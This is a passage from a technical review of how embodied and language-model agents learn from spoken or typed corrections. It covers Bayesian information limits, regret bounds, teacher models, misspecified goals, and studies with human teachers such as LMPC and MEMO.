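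In GPL's rooms, by contrast, rewards worked poorly and sentences worked well. One likely reason is that GPL's corrections named a room the agent had no other way of knowing about, whereas the sentences in McCallum and colleagues' script mostly contain a judgment of an action and the reason for it. GPL's agents also received only one total reward per attempt, which is much less informative than a reward for each event. The comparison suggests that sentences work better than rewards mainly when they contain a fact the agent lacks.

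### Varied wording

GPL could handle only the exact phrases in its training data. To address this, Xi and colleagues passed every sentence through Sentence-BERT, a pretrained network that gives similar codes to sentences with similar meanings, and had GPT-4 rewrite each template in 70 to 200 ways. Training on the rewritten sentences raised the average score across the four simulations from 48% to 58%.

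In these tests, GPT-4 also acted as the teacher. At every step, it received the true state of the simulation and the scripted feedback, then chose whether to speak, what to mention and how to phrase it. An agent trained on only one template would struggle with such a teacher. In the message-delivery game, agents trained on templates with only hindsight or only foresight did no better than the agent trained without language.

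But unfamiliar wording explains only part of the gap. In HomeGrid, the template agent scored 0.325 with familiar templates, while the agent trained on varied wording scored 0.442 with GPT-4's free phrasing. Xi and colleagues conclude that varied language helps agents better understand the task itself. Another possible explanation is that varied sentences made the recorded runs harder to memorize, since the HomeGrid agents trained on only 100 of them.

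The tests put the agent trained without language at a slight disadvantage, because it too received GPT-4's comments. Without them, its HomeGrid score rose from 0.212 to 0.235, still below the score of every agent trained with feedback, though only slightly below the hindsight agent's.

### Benefits in training and benefits in the session

An agent trained with feedback may do well on a test because the feedback improved its skills during training, or because feedback guides it during the test. Only the second counts as following corrections. Researchers can tell the two apart by withholding feedback during the test.

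When Xi and colleagues did this, their agent performed about as well as the one trained without language, and better in some simulations. Much of its advantage therefore came from feedback during the test. Its score also rose steadily as they gave feedback more often. *Is Feedback All You Need?* (2023), an earlier BabyAI study by McCallum and colleagues, found instead that feedback during training was usually enough, though sometimes it helped only if it continued in the test.

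The results for the later BabyAI agent are harder to interpret. Its performance collapsed when McCallum and colleagues withheld the feedback sentences or inserted random ones. This suggests that it depended heavily on corrections, but part of the collapse may have come from giving the network a kind of input it had never seen in training. Reversed feedback would have been a better test than random sentences, because it looks normal and only its content is wrong. In another test, the researchers ended each attempt as soon as the agent picked up a wrong object. Agents trained with feedback did almost as well as before, so they can't have been trying one object after another and waiting for a comment.

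Most of these agents also get just one attempt at a task, with feedback along the way. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a language model agent that, like GPL, starts over after each failure and keeps a record of earlier attempts. It has no teacher, and writes its own comments on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. Unlike GPL's training, its training encourages early exploration by giving each attempt partial credit for the rewards of later ones. An agent like this would make a good comparison for any study of corrections, since it shows what retrying and reflecting can achieve without a teacher.

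### What a script can and cannot stand in for

Scripted corrections are well suited to showing cause and effect because a researcher can put two agents in the same state, force the same mistake and vary only the sentence that follows. Watkins and colleagues, for instance, replaced a set fraction of waypoints with wrong ones and found that high error rates seriously hurt performance. A script can also respond to whatever the agent does. *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* (2026) points out that recorded human dialogue can't do this for agents that ask a guide for directions. The recorded answers are valid only while the agent stays on the recorded route, so it can't learn to recover from its own mistakes.

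Scripted feedback can't show how people actually give corrections, and people say less. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) tested a household agent on 50 tasks with both a simulated user and a real one. The person's answers to the agent's questions averaged 4.3 words, compared with 30.2 for the simulated user. The agent succeeded 27 times with the person and 29 times with the simulation, so short answers did little harm overall. Most of the extra failures occurred when the answer didn't distinguish the target from similar objects, a goal ambiguity that a wordier teacher would have removed.

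People also make complaints that GPL's script could not express, such as that they have to repeat themselves. In the conversations with AI assistants that *PersonaForge* (2026) analyzes, users pointed out errors in 39% of multi-turn sessions, and their most common complaint by far was that the assistant had lost track of the context.

Another problem is that silence is harder to interpret from a person than from a script. A script gives feedback whenever its rules call for it, so an agent can safely take its silence to mean that all is well. A person may be silent because they are satisfied or because they weren't looking. *TellOnce* (2026) compared a simulated user of coding agents with five AI researchers at 790 moments, at 433 of which the researchers had said nothing. Where they had made a correction, the simulated user identified the preference behind it only 67% of the time, so even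 a simulation that speaks at the right moments can be wrong about what the person wants.

Finally, *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 972 corrections, some true and some false, in a text-based household simulation. The agent could accept a correction, reject it, inspect the surroundings or ask the speaker. When inspections were complete, it judged every correction accurately, but so did a simple rule of always checking. Its advantage over that rule was that it spent less effort on actions and questions when the speaker's answers were perfect, and a simple threshold on effort did equally well. Inspecting the house can verify claims about it, but can't reveal whether a person has misstated what they want.

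## How much a correction can reveal about the goal

Probability theory offers a way to measure how much an agent can learn from a correction. The agent starts with a set of goals that the person might have in mind and a probability for each, called the *prior*. It also needs a model of the teacher: the probability P(c | g, h) that a person with goal g would say c after the history h, which includes the instruction and all attempts and corrections so far. When the person says c, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*,

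P(g | h, c) = P(c | g, h) · P(g | h) / Σ P(c | g′, h) · P(g′ | h),

where the sum runs over all possible goals g′. Goals that would have made c likely gain probability and the others lose it. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next correction.

Suppose a robot has pushed a block, and three goals are equally likely: the person wants the block slightly further left, much further left or further up. The person would say "Move a little left" with probability 0.6 if they had the first goal, 0.3 if they had the second (people use "a little" loosely) and 0.05 if they had the third (a slip of the tongue). After the person says it, the three goals have probabilities of 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05.

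*Entropy* measures how much uncertainty such a set of probabilities contains:

H = −Σ p(g) · log₂ p(g).

Entropy is measured in bits. With n equally likely goals, it is log₂ n, so each bit of information halves the number of candidates. It is zero when the agent is certain of the goal. The *information gain* from a correction is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. In the block example, the gain is about 0.4 of the original 1.6 bits.

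Two limits follow. Entropy can't fall below zero, so no correction can remove more uncertainty about the goal than there was. The average gain also can't exceed the entropy of the correction itself, which is at most log₂ of the number of sentences the teacher might say. (A single correction can increase the entropy, for instance by contradicting something the agent was nearly sure of, but the average gain is never negative.)

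### Counting the bits in the 2018 tasks

If the room task's 3,240 versions are equally likely, the agent starts with 11.7 bits of uncertainty. The instruction specifies one of 108 combinations of object and square, which removes 6.8 bits. The other 4.9 bits are uncertainty about which of 30 possible pairs of rooms the object and square are in. A correction that identifies the object's room removes log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, and one that identifies the square's room removes log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. After both, further corrections add no information about the task.

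Yes-or-no corrections supply much less information. If the agent picks one of six rooms at random and learns only whether the object is there, it has a 1 in 6 chance of gaining 2.6 bits and a 5 in 6 chance of gaining 0.26, for an average of 0.65 bits.

These 4.9 bits consist entirely of missing facts, so GPL's corrections in the rooms remove none of the ambiguity about the goal, however much they raise the completion rate.

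The goal in block pushing is ambiguous, but its uncertainty has no fixed number of bits because the target can be anywhere on a continuous surface, so one has to choose a resolution. With 100 equally likely cells, specifying the target's position takes 6.6 bits. Of the five obstacles, the instruction names one of the two nearest the target. If it names all five equally often, it supplies log₂ 5 − 1, or about 1.3 bits, and leaves 5.3. If directional corrections come in eight directions and two sizes ("a little" and "a lot"), each can supply at most 4 bits. The correction "Touch the red block" supplies none, since the instruction has already named the block.

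These counts conflict with a 2018 slide on which Co-Reyes and colleagues credited language feedback with 230 bits per intervention and scalar feedback (a single number) with one bit. The whole room task contains only 11.7 bits. The script for the rooms has about 36 possible sentences, so a correction can carry at most 5.2 bits. Once the agent knows the instruction, only 14 of those sentences can occur, which lowers the limit to 3.8 bits. The slide gives no derivation, but 230 bits is about what it takes to store a 29-character sentence at eight bits per character, so the figure may reflect only the length of a text.

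A yes-or-no answer or a choice between two options can convey at most one bit about the goal. The total rewards that Co-Reyes and colleagues compared with language can convey more, because they can take many values. In block pushing, an ideal learner that knew the reward formula could use each total to narrow the target's location to something like a curve on the surface, and a few attempts might be enough to find it.

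### Information available and information used

Even 0.65 bits at a time would be enough for an ideal agent. If it searched by elimination, first for the object's room and then for the square's, it would complete about 87% of the subgoals on average on its sixth attempt, while the trained agent completed 9%. (The ideal agent would hardly need the answers, since it could see for itself what was in each room.)

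Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why meta-training pushes a network with memory toward the result Bayes' rule would give, even if, like GPL's, the network contains no list of goals and nobody programmed it to apply the rule. Each training session uses a randomly drawn task. Among the sessions that have gone the same way so far, tasks occur in proportion to their posterior probabilities. A network that learns to predict what comes next as well as possible across those sessions therefore behaves as if it had computed the posterior. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on prediction tasks and slot-machine problems. The trained networks behaved much like ideal Bayesian agents, and their internal computations had a similar structure.

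GPL's network learned to predict the actions of experts. The best possible prediction is an average of the experts' choices, weighted by the posterior:

π(a | s, h) = Σ P(g | h) · π*_g(a | s),

where π*_g is the expert for task g. This average can be a very poor way to act. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, give the example of an agent in a corridor with a goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there, but the agent sees only the nearby squares. Half of the experts it imitates go left and half go right. The perfect imitator therefore steps left or right at random until one end comes into view, when it should pick a direction and turn back if it is wrong.

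This averaging probably explains why GPL made so little use of "you are in the wrong room". The network may have learned what the correction meant without learning how to search, so its low score doesn't show that it failed to learn this meaning. Weihs and colleagues propose imitating the expert only where the agent has enough information to reproduce the expert's choice, and training with rewards everywhere else. Across their tests, this worked better than imitation or reinforcement learning alone.

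An agent with limited ability can also leave information unused. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures information relative to a particular class of predictors. The *usable information* in a sentence is how much it improves the best prediction that any member of the class can make. Processing a message can't add information in the ordinary sense, but it can add usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) compares this to the way models learn more easily from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) than from raw strings of words. For example, the pretrained sentence encoder in the HomeGrid experiments adds no information to a paraphrase but makes it easier for a small network to use.

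Training can also change how much of a correction a model uses. Klissarov and colleagues found that language models they hadn't trained tended to repeat their first answer after a hint. The models they trained revised their answers more readily, although the teacher had the same information to offer both.

### How quickly an agent can learn from feedback

Bits measure how much a correction narrows the possibilities, but a person usually cares more about how many attempts the agent will waste. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) study this mathematically in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In each round, the agent chooses an action, receives feedback in words, and earns a reward between 0 and 1 that it never sees. Its *regret* is the total reward it has lost by not always choosing the best action. A *hypothesis* is a description of the problem that determines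 both the rewards and the feedback.

Their guarantee depends on three conditions:

1. The true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, and the agent can work out the reward of any action under any hypothesis.
2. The agent can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with a piece of feedback. Formally, it has access to a loss ℓ(a, o, η) that is zero when hypothesis η fits feedback o on action a, and positive when it does not.
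3. The feedback is unbiased. It may be noisy, but on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

The difficulty of a problem depends on its *transfer eluder dimension*. Suppose one hypothesis generates the feedback on a series of actions, and we add up how much worse a second hypothesis fits that feedback than the best-fitting one does. A further action *depends* on the series if any two hypotheses for which this total is at most ε² also agree on the action's reward to within ε. Otherwise the action is *independent*, meaning that two hypotheses can both remain plausible after the feedback so far and still disagree about its reward. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it, at some tolerance no smaller than ε. Roughly, it is the number of times the agent can still be unsure of its next action's reward despite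 the feedback it has received.

Xu and colleagues calculate it for a problem with L steps and S options at each step, where the reward is 1 only if every step is right. For the same four kinds of feedback, the right-hand column below shows the most corrections an ideal agent could need in the room task, with two rooms to identify. This assumes the agent learns nothing by looking around.

| Feedback | Order of the dimension | Rooms |
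|---|---|---|
| Whether everything was right | S^L | 29 |
| Where the first mistake was | S · L | 9 |
| How to fix the first mistake | L | 2 |
| The whole solution | 1 | 1 |

GPL's usual corrections are of the third kind. With ten options at each of five steps, the third row gives a value of around 5, while the first gives around 100,000. In this sense, language can be exponentially more efficient than reward. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) later used the same framework to argue that a language model needs fewer examples when it learns from written critiques than when it learns only whether its answers are right.

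Xu and colleagues also prove that, if feedback always lets the agent distinguish hypotheses that predict different rewards, the dimension is no larger than the corresponding one for learning from reward. They then give an algorithm, HELiX, that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the feedback so far. If some action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. If not, it takes the action with the highest reward that any of them predicts. Its regret after T rounds is at most on the order of

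T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d,

where d is the dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that are meaningfully different. The bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. It shrinks slowly, however. Halving the guaranteed average loss takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the loss ℓ has a suitable form.

The bound is almost uninformative for a session with five or ten corrections. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, it falls below the worst possible regret, T, only when T is greater than d², which means more than 25 rounds for a problem of dimension 5. The theory is more useful for ranking kinds of feedback than for predicting how a short session will go.

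A problem with a high dimension isn't necessarily hard, because an agent doesn't always need to know everything about a goal to achieve it. For example, if the teacher names the best action, the agent can act perfectly from then on, even if it knows nothing about the rewards of the other actions and the dimension is infinite.

Xu and colleagues tested a version of HELiX in which a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposed several hypotheses and scored actions under each. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, this version earned more reward than the same model prompted to reason to a single hypothesis and action. A model may therefore leave some information unused because it settles on one explanation too early.

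### Modeling the person's choice of words

The second of Xu and colleagues' conditions assumes that the agent can tell which goals fit a sentence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to do this. They treat any feedback as a choice from a set of options, whether or not the person thinks of it that way. If r is the reward function that describes what the person wants, the probability of choosing option c from the set C is

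P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The *grounding* ψ links each option to robot behavior, because a reward function can score a movement but not a sentence. For language, ψ(c) is the set of all movements consistent with the sentence, and r(ψ(c)) is their average reward. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random and the agent learns nothing from it. As β grows, the agent can treat the choice as proof that none of the alternatives was better.

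An agent can learn more from a correction than its literal meaning by considering what the person could have said instead. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so. Likewise, someone who says "Move a little left" chose not to say "a lot." Linguists call this *pragmatic* reasoning.

A correction can also mislead the agent. The agent has to guess which options the person considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. For example, a person would probably say "Touch the red block" only if the agent had pushed the wrong block. GPL's script for block pushing generates corrections without regard to the kind of mistake, so it may produce this sentence after the agent has pushed the right block to the wrong place. An agent that assumed the speaker was human would falsely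 conclude that it had chosen the wrong block. An agent trained on the script might likewise misinterpret a real person's corrections.

Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, assuming that each piece depends only on the reward function. Spoken corrections often break this assumption. The meaning of "a bit more" depends on the previous correction, and when a person repeats a sentence because the robot ignored it, the repetition does not provide the same evidence again. The teacher model must therefore account for the history h.

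An agent can use the same mathematics to decide what to ask for, by calculating which kind of feedback has the highest expected information gain. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were best early, when the agent knew little about the reward, and comparisons between two movements were best later, for fine-tuning. A comparison supplies at most one bit, but a sentence like "The robot should move faster" can supply more because it also identifies which aspect of the movement matters. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) found that a robot learned people's preferences better and in less time from such sentences than from comparisons.

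### Goals the learner cannot represent

All of these calculations assume that the person's actual goal is on the agent's list. If it isn't, Bayes' rule still distributes all the probability among the goals that are. Entropy measures only how sure the agent is, so it may fall with every correction even though the agent is becoming surer of a wrong goal.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with a robot arm that carries a cup. People corrected the arm by pushing it, but the reasoning applies equally to corrections in words. In one task, the robot's model of what people might care about included the cup's height above the table but not whether the cup was upright. When a person pushed the arm to straighten the cup, the push also changed the cup's height. A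 standard learner treated this as evidence about the preferred height and began to move the cup up and down unnecessarily.

The researchers' solution is to estimate β along with the goal instead of fixing it in advance. If a push makes sense under some goal on the list, the estimate is high and the robot learns from the push as usual. If the push looks inefficient under every goal, the estimate is low and the robot mostly ignores it. Twelve people tried both versions. When they corrected something the robot could not represent, the version that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the behavior they wanted, and participants reported less unintended learning. When they corrected something it could represent, the two versions did about equally well. The new version still couldn't learn to keep the cup upright, and only avoided learning something wrong instead.

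A robot can infer the wrong goal with high confidence from a single example. In one test, Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide a robot arm so that the cup it held stayed away from their bodies, a goal the robot could not represent. Some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, a goal it could represent, and from one such path the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people's paths passed close to the laptop, and combining all the demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence. Adding more possible goals doesn't necessarily help, because with enough of them, one will fit almost any single correction. The researchers conclude that detecting such errors takes many varied examples. Their method also can't distinguish a wrong list of goals from a wrong model of how people choose their corrections.

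For a meta-trained network, the training tasks implicitly define the list of possible goals. Ortega and colleagues likewise assume that the true task is among those the network trained on. GPL trained only on tasks in which the block had to reach a certain spot, so it had no chance to learn that a person might care about the route. It would probably treat a complaint about the route as information about the target.

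### Goals that no correction can separate

Even with the right list of goals, a perfect model of the teacher and unlimited time, some uncertainty can remain. Dividing Bayes' rule for one goal by Bayes' rule for another gives

Suppose an agent is deciding between two possible goals, g and g′, when it receives a correction c after an interaction history h. Bayes' rule gives the new odds between the goals: P(g | h, c) / P(g′ | h, c) = [P(c | g, h) / P(c | g′, h)] · [P(g | h) / P(g′ | h)]. The last ratio is the odds before the correction, and the ratio it is multiplied by is how much the correction changes them. If the correction is equally likely under both goals, the odds stay the same.

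If the person would say the same things with the same probabilities under both goals, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the correction doesn't change the goals' relative odds. When this is true in every situation that comes up, no number of corrections will change the odds. If the two goals also start out equally likely and one of them is the true goal, at least one bit of uncertainty remains.

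A person may want the scissors in the top drawer because that is where they always keep them, or because they want them out of a child's reach. Both goals lead to the same corrections in a kitchen where the top drawer is high up, but not in one where it is low.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this limit for reward functions. It treats a source of data, such as demonstrations or comparisons, as a function that maps each reward function to the data it would produce. Even infinite data can only narrow the possibilities to the set of reward functions that would produce that same data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same analysis to people who choose according to an exponential rule like Jeon and colleagues'. If two reward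 functions lead to identical behavior under that rule, a learner that sees only the behavior can't tell them apart.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the group leads to the same behavior wherever the agent will act. The robot doesn't need to know why the scissors belong in the drawer while it stays in the first kitchen, but not knowing can cause harm when it moves to a different one. Skalse and colleagues note that combining data from several tasks can reduce the ambiguity. Corrections from varied situations may therefore reveal more about a goal than a much larger number from a single situation.

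More computation can't overcome this limit. A larger network may find more usable information in the same corrections, but Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data. In the second kitchen, what the robot does with the scissors will depend on which of the two goals its training made more likely.

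## Studies with human teachers

Any calculation of what a correction can reveal depends on assumptions about how people choose their words. Studies with human teachers can test those assumptions and measure how many corrections a person gives before the agent does what they want.

### What people say when they can say anything

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs play an online game. In each pair, a learner steered a robot and had eight seconds to collect colored shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see these values. After each round, the teacher could send any messages they liked. Each pair played ten rounds with different layouts but the same rule for which colors and shapes were valuable.

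The ambiguity here is almost entirely about the goal. The learner can see every object and steer without trouble, so it only has to find out what the teacher values.

Sumers and colleagues used a simple classifier to sort the messages into three kinds. They then gave an artificial learner messages of only one kind, drawn from the whole collection, and tested it on new layouts. The score is the percentage of the highest possible points, averaged over the first ten messages.

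| Kind of message | Example | Rounds with such a message | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "Not a good move" | 63% | 50.4 |
| Description | "I think Yellow is bad" | 34% | 58.2 |
| Command | "Top left would have been better" | 6% | 31.7 |

The learner assumes that an object's value is the sum of unknown weights w for its features, such as "yellow" or "square". From each message it extracts a number ζ for how positive the message sounds and a list f of the features the message is about. It then treats the message as a noisy measurement,

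ζ = f · w + noise,

and updates its estimate of w with Bayes' rule. For an evaluation, f counts the features of the objects the learner has just collected. For a command, it counts the features of everything in the corner the teacher named. For a description, it contains only the features mentioned.

Descriptions probably work best because they can isolate one feature, as "I think Yellow is bad" does. A corner may hold both good and bad objects, and praise for the corner is spread over all of them.

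Teachers mostly gave descriptions early on and switched to evaluations as the learner improved. Commands may have been rare because dictating a route in this game is harder than saying which objects are good. For someone directing a block push, a command such as "a bit to the left" would be easiest. Still, the script for GPL's rooms consisted of commands, which revealed the least about preferences in this study.

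The researchers then paired 148 new people with three artificial learners. One took messages literally and scored 34.7. A small neural network trained on the earlier games scored 35.0. The best learner scored 42.8. It interpreted messages as the literal learner did, but also assumed that naming something without an opinion ("pink circles") means approval and that features the teacher doesn't mention are not worth pursuing. Human learners scored 44.3, but they had the advantage of seeing their points after each round.

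When the same learners received recorded messages meant for someone else, they did about as well at first as with live teachers, but fell behind in later rounds. The live teachers were watching and could respond to the learners' actual mistakes.

### Training a language model on its own lessons

These learners worked in a single game and relied on hand-written lists of words for its colors and shapes. Language models made it possible to teach many robot tasks through the same chat window. For *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 people who were neither researchers nor engineers to teach 78 tasks to five simulated robots: a robot dog, a mobile robot with one arm, two different two-armed robots, and an arm with a three-fingered hand. The tasks ranged from opening a drawer halfway to hopping while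 turning counterclockwise.

The language model, Google's PaLM 2-S, writes *reward code*, a short program that specifies what the robot should try to achieve. To pick up an apple, for example, the code might first reward bringing the gripper close to the apple, then raising the apple 25 cm. A motion planner searches in simulation for the movements that earn the most reward. The person watches the result and types a correction, and the model writes new code. The session ends when the person declares success. If that hasn't happened after seven rounds, it ends in failure.

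The untrained model succeeded in 39.4% of sessions on the 27 tasks that the researchers had set aside for testing. To improve it, they used 299 successful sessions on the other 51 tasks. Such a session has the form

P, L, code₁, c₁, code₂, c₂, …, codeₙ, success,

where P describes the robot and the commands it accepts, L is the instruction and the cᵢ are corrections. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict everything after the instruction, including what the person would say. This is meta-training by imitation. Unlike GPL, it needs no expert for each task, because people's own judgments of success select the sessions worth imitating.

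The trained model, called LMPC-Rollouts, uses its predictions to plan. At each turn, it does the following:

1. It generates eight possible continuations of the session, with imagined corrections as well as code.
2. It keeps those that reach an end within a length limit. Since it trained only on successful sessions, it treats any ending as a success.
3. It picks the continuation with the fewest turns and runs only the first piece of code in it. If none reached an end, it picks one at random.
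4. When the person replies, it repeats the process with the real correction in place of the imagined one.

LMPC stands for language model predictive control. In *model predictive control*, a controller plans several steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again.

Adding failed sessions to the training data lowered success on the unseen tasks by 14 points. Leaving out machine-written rewordings of people's messages lowered it by 7 points, which fits Xi and colleagues' finding that varied wording helps.

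### Better first guesses and better use of corrections

Liang and colleagues compared LMPC-Rollouts with three alternatives: the original model, the same model with five similar successes from the training data added to its prompt (*retrieval*), and LMPC-Skip. LMPC-Skip was trained on the same successful sessions as LMPC-Rollouts but learned to produce the final code directly, without the mistakes and corrections in between. The teachers did not know which model they were talking to. The table gives results for the unseen tasks. Its last column, calculated from the others, shows what share of the sessions that failed on the first turn eventually succeeded.

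| Model | Success | Success on first turn | Success on a later turn | Success after a failed first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 27% |
| Retrieval | 51.9% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 33% |
| LMPC-Skip | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 31% |
| LMPC-Rollouts | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 48% |

LMPC-Rollouts raised the success rate by 26.9 points. Almost two-thirds of that gain, 17.3 points, came on the first turn, before the person had corrected anything, so it came from better guesses about the instruction. The average number of turns in successful sessions also fell, from 2.4 to 1.9. Those turns include the instruction, so the number of corrections fell from 1.4 to 0.9, although the paper's summary calls all the turns corrections. Better first guesses also account for some of this drop.

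Comparing LMPC-Skip with LMPC-Rollouts helps separate the two kinds of improvement. LMPC-Skip learned which code people tend to accept for a given instruction, and it was the best model on the first turn. When its first attempt failed, however, it recovered only slightly more often than the original model. LMPC-Rollouts, which also learned how sessions get from a wrong answer to a right one, recovered in almost half of such cases. This suggests that training improved how LMPC-Rollouts responds to corrections, not just its guesses and coding.

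The last column is slightly unfair to LMPC-Skip, which solved more tasks on the first turn and so was left with harder ones. If LMPC-Rollouts eventually solved all of the extra 6.9% of sessions that LMPC-Skip solved on the first turn, excluding them would lower its recovery rate to 42%, still above LMPC-Skip's 31%.

The first-turn gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance, because each model had a median of only four sessions per task, or roughly 100 across the unseen tasks. The later gap of 14 points is less likely to be due to chance. The same pattern appeared on the training tasks, where LMPC-Skip led by 11 points on the first turn and trailed by 7 afterward.

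Some of LMPC-Rollouts' advantage may come from search, since it picks from eight continuations while LMPC-Skip generates a single answer. People also rated whether each response did what they had just asked. After the first turn, 26.5% of LMPC-Rollouts' responses got a good rating, compared with 24.7% for LMPC-Skip and 18.1% for the original model. By this more direct measure, the two trained models used corrections almost equally well, but neither usually did what the person wanted.

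Part of the improvement came from producing valid code more often, not from understanding people better. The original model produced invalid code in 17.4% of all sessions, and LMPC-Rollouts did so in 7.8%. Code that ignored the person's feedback also became less common, but the drop was smaller, from 16.8% to 11.3%. A language model sorted these failures, so the figures are approximate. A comparison with teachers who could type only "try again" would show how much the content of the corrections contributes to the improvement.

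The gains also stopped after one round of training. When the researchers trained the models again on data that included the improved models' own sessions, success on unseen tasks fell slightly.

### New bodies and real robots

Liang and colleagues also trained the models on only three of the robots and tested them on the other two, a pair of industrial arms and the arm with the three-fingered hand. These robots accept different commands, which the model learns about only from the description in its prompt. LMPC-Rollouts succeeded 31.5 percentage points more often than the original model, and LMPC-Skip 18.6 points more often. The models had therefore learned more than a stock of programs for particular robots. LMPC-Rollouts' larger gain fits the idea that it had learned something general about how lessons proceed, though this test doesn't separate success on the first turn from success on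 later ones.

The researchers also had people teach eight tasks to a real robot dog and a real mobile arm, with four or five sessions per task for each model. Average success rose from 53.8% with one model to 75% with the other, but successful sessions averaged 2.9 turns with both. Success rates improved for hopping, trotting and pushing a can, and were identical for the other five tasks.

The trained model may have learned faster even though the average number of turns did not change. The average covers only successful sessions, so a model that succeeds at harder tasks may add long sessions that would otherwise have been excluded as failures. But in "downward dog", where both models always succeeded, the trained model took 2.8 turns and the original 1.3. The real-robot results therefore provide no evidence that training reduced how much people had to say.

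Some of the remaining failures were execution errors. LMPC-Rollouts always knocked over a can in simulation but did so only 20% of the time in reality, because the real arm didn't move fast enough. The real robot dog learned to hop while turning but often tripped after a few hops.

### How far is "a bit to the left"?

Liang and colleagues point out that "move a bit to the left" can mean different movements depending on who says it, and that a good learner should notice the difference. Their method takes the teacher into account, but not in a way that solves this problem.

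During training, a label on each session identified its teacher. The researchers scored the teachers by their success rates, giving more credit for difficult tasks, and replaced the best teachers' labels with a shared label, "top-user". During testing, the model always received the "top-user" label, no matter who was typing.

A label that never changes gives the model no information about the person it is talking to. If one person uses "a bit" to mean two centimeters and another uses it to mean ten, the model starts with the same estimate for both, presumably close to what the best teachers meant. Only what each person says next can show the difference.

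In tests on the robot dog and the mobile arm, removing the label nevertheless lowered success on unseen tasks by 10.5 points for LMPC-Rollouts and 26.1 for LMPC-Skip. The label probably prompts the model to write the kind of code that appears in good lessons. The ten top teachers had covered only 11 of the training tasks, so the model must have applied what it learned from them to tasks they never taught. It still needed the other teachers' data, since training on the top teachers' data alone gave much worse results.

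Conditioning on the best teachers may help those teachers more than other people. With LMPC-Rollouts, success on unseen tasks rose by 26.3 points for the top teachers and by 18.9 for everyone else. This could mean that the model had adapted to the top teachers' style, or that good teachers benefit more from a better model.

It is less clear what makes a good teacher. When GPT-4 sorted the messages, both groups gave detailed feedback, but the top teachers were kinder and used fewer exact numbers. One top teacher recommended talking to the robot as if to a toddler who knows the vocabulary of a physics textbook. Practice seems to have made little difference. People's average success with the original model changed by less than one point between the first and second halves of the study, so the trained models' gains probably don't come from teachers becoming more experienced.

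Older systems assigned fixed values to words of degree. In *Guided Policy Search for Parameterized Skills using Adverbs* (2021), "a little" and "much" are multipliers, so "A little higher and much more to the left" becomes 1 and −3 regardless of the speaker. Newer systems leave the interpretation to a language model. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) prompts the model to apply "a little more" to whatever the person last changed, and to ask an open question after an unclear remark such as "This doesn't feel good". This helps the robot identify what to change, but not how much change that particular person wants.

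Language models can also treat words alike when the speaker meant different things by them. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to increase the share of time that workers spend on a task, using ten words from "slightly" to "drastically". The ten words produced only five typical answers, and "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%. When the prompt also gave the current share, that number affected the answer far more than the word did. From a starting point of 75%, every word typically led to 80%. Tabach did not collect human answers for comparison, and a small model's choices about percentages may not carry over to robot movements. But if a robot's model treats "slightly" and "somewhat" as the same, a person can't use those words to fine-tune a movement.

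### Fewer corrections in later studies

Since 2024, several groups have tried to reduce the number of corrections teachers need to give by storing earlier ones for later tasks instead of training on them. These systems use much stronger language models than PaLM 2-S and have no outer loop.

In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 224 corrections from 20 people, who watched a simulated robot arm attempt 20 tasks and corrected it in their own words. Their system, MEMO, stores these corrections along with code that worked, and a language model merges related entries into more general advice. The researchers then tested five new tasks on a real arm, five times each, with up to five corrections per attempt. MEMO succeeded 88% of the time with an average of 1.52 corrections. The method Zha and colleagues used for the robot with the scissors,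 which stores corrections without merging them or keeping code templates, succeeded 60% of the time with an average of 2.76 corrections when given the same human feedback.

Merging also removes disagreement between teachers. When stored corrections conflict, MEMO favors the ones that are consistent with code that has worked before. This is sensible if one person was mistaken about how to open a door, but if two people want different things, one of them will probably have to repeat the correction every time.

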